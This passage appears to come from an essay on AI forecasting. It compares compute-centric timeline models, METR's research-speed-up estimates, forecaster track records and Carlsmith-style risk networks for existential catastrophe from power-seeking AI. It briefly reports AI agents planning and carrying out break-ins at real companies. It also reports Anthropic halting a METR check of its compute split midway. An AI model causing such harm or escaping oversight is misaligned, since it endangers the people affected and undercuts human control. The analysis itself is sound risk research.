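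Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameters and missing mechanisms as possible causes of the error. One of their leading explanations was how the model handles AI that is close to automating coding, but they reached no strong conclusion.

Cotra's calculation suggests how much the models may have missed. Progress also comes from larger training runs, not just software research, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in software research, labour has to become four to nine times as effective. Ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the pace for months may take about a tenfold gain. Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain, though people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

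A tenfold gain would also be a problem for METR's simpler model, in which it means that AI does 90% of the research work. With mid-range values, going from 37.5% in January 2026 to 90% takes a 2,200-fold increase in effective compute. Nine months at the 13-fold yearly rate gives only a sevenfold increase, and even the most favourable ends of Kwa's ranges require a 27-fold increase. Either automation came much faster than the model allows, or the tenfold estimate is much too high. Kwa had written in a note for METR that testing the model on older data was probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

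Some evidence suggests that the faster forecasts have overshot. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolating METR's time horizon gives tasks 33 times as long as AI can handle inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as it can handle inside Google. This gap makes benchmark time horizons a poor measure of how close a company is to replacing its researchers. It doesn't refute the speed-up, because a company can still save a lot of time by giving AI thousands of short tasks.

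Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that forecasters should have revised their estimates months earlier. Six weeks before METR's findings, Anthropic had published its own estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up.

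### How other forecasters did

Most other forecasters made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
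| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when the leaders predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. He rates AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so their errors were more about AI itself than about its economic effects.

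Superforecasters also tend to give low probabilities of catastrophe, but their record of forecasting AI progress is only weak evidence against those estimates. Their low overall probability on Carlsmith's questions came from doubts about the later steps, such as huge damage and disempowerment, which Todd's questions don't cover.

### What 2026 settled in the older risk networks

The final outcome that a risk network forecasts is almost useless for scoring it. Carlsmith's original estimate gave a 95% chance of reaching 2070 without an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and Thorstad's gave almost 100%. If no such catastrophe happens by then, that will favour Thorstad's estimate over Carlsmith's by a factor of only 1.05.

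Some earlier steps are already close to settled. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them if so. AI agents have since planned and carried out break-ins at real companies and solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, and developers earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI. People could still argue about whether current systems have enough strategic awareness to qualify. If they do, both probabilities become 100%. This changes the product of each person's answers as follows, with the later answers left alone:

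| | Original product | With the first two steps settled |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 10% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 2% | 5% |
| Wallace | 2% | 21% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer had nearly the same total but now differ by a factor of four, because Wallace's doubts were mostly about whether anyone could build APS systems. The widest disagreement has hardly narrowed, since Kokotajlo's product is still more than 400,000 times Thorstad's. The new products may be too low, because the reviewers considered arrivals as late as 2070, and an early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe.

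The rest of Carlsmith's chain is still unresolved. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that current training doesn't reliably prevent harmful behaviour, but they did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. Pilditch's network is about AGI, so these events settle less of it. The year's main surprise was that, if METR is right, AI can speed up AI research considerably before HLMI exists. MTAIR's map can't represent that feedback because it has no loops.

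People may also disagree about whether an intermediate event has happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Other variables stay hidden, such as how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this split, which would have given race models a real figure for safety investment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

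Agreement between risk modellers is hard to interpret because many of them borrow from Carlsmith. Froolow's headline risk of 1.6% is close to Pilditch's 1.7% by 2070, but the two figures only weakly confirm each other. Froolow's would be 17.3% with a different choice of average, and Pilditch's depends heavily on one guessed input, so a risk network's result can change greatly without any new evidence about AI.

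Coherence is a useful test, but it is easy to pass. Lifland and Nanda each gave six answers that multiply almost exactly to their overall estimates of the risk, 30% and 9% respectively, though at most one of those estimates can be right.

### Errors in a combined model

Compute-centric models were wrong about things that can be measured, such as how fast software improves and how much AI helps researchers, so forecasters could notice the errors and revise the models. A risk network can be just as wrong about whether governments will respond in time or whether alignment is hard, but the error may go unnoticed until the answer matters.

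Joining the two kinds of model can multiply their errors. Suppose the true chance of advanced AI arriving in 2027 is 40%, and the true risk of catastrophe if it does is also 40%. Arrival in 2027 then contributes 16 percentage points to the total risk. If the compute-centric model and the risk network each give half the correct probability, the estimated contribution is 20% × 20%, or 4 points.

Errors in the two models can also cancel. If the true probabilities are 40% for arrival by a given date and 40% for the harm given arrival, the correct combined estimate is 16%. A compute-centric model that gives 20% and a risk network that gives 80% also produce 16%, but by accident. When forecasters later correct the arrival probability to 40%, the combined estimate rises to 32%. Correcting the part that people can test makes the combined forecast worse, because the error in the untested part is no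 longer offset.

The two kinds of model are likely to err in the same direction when they depend on the same people or assumptions. The AI Futures Project's judgements supply the 75% risk in Gan's takeoff scenario as well as arrival dates. Someone who underestimates how quickly AI will automate research may expect advanced AI too late and also assume that safety researchers will have years to prepare.
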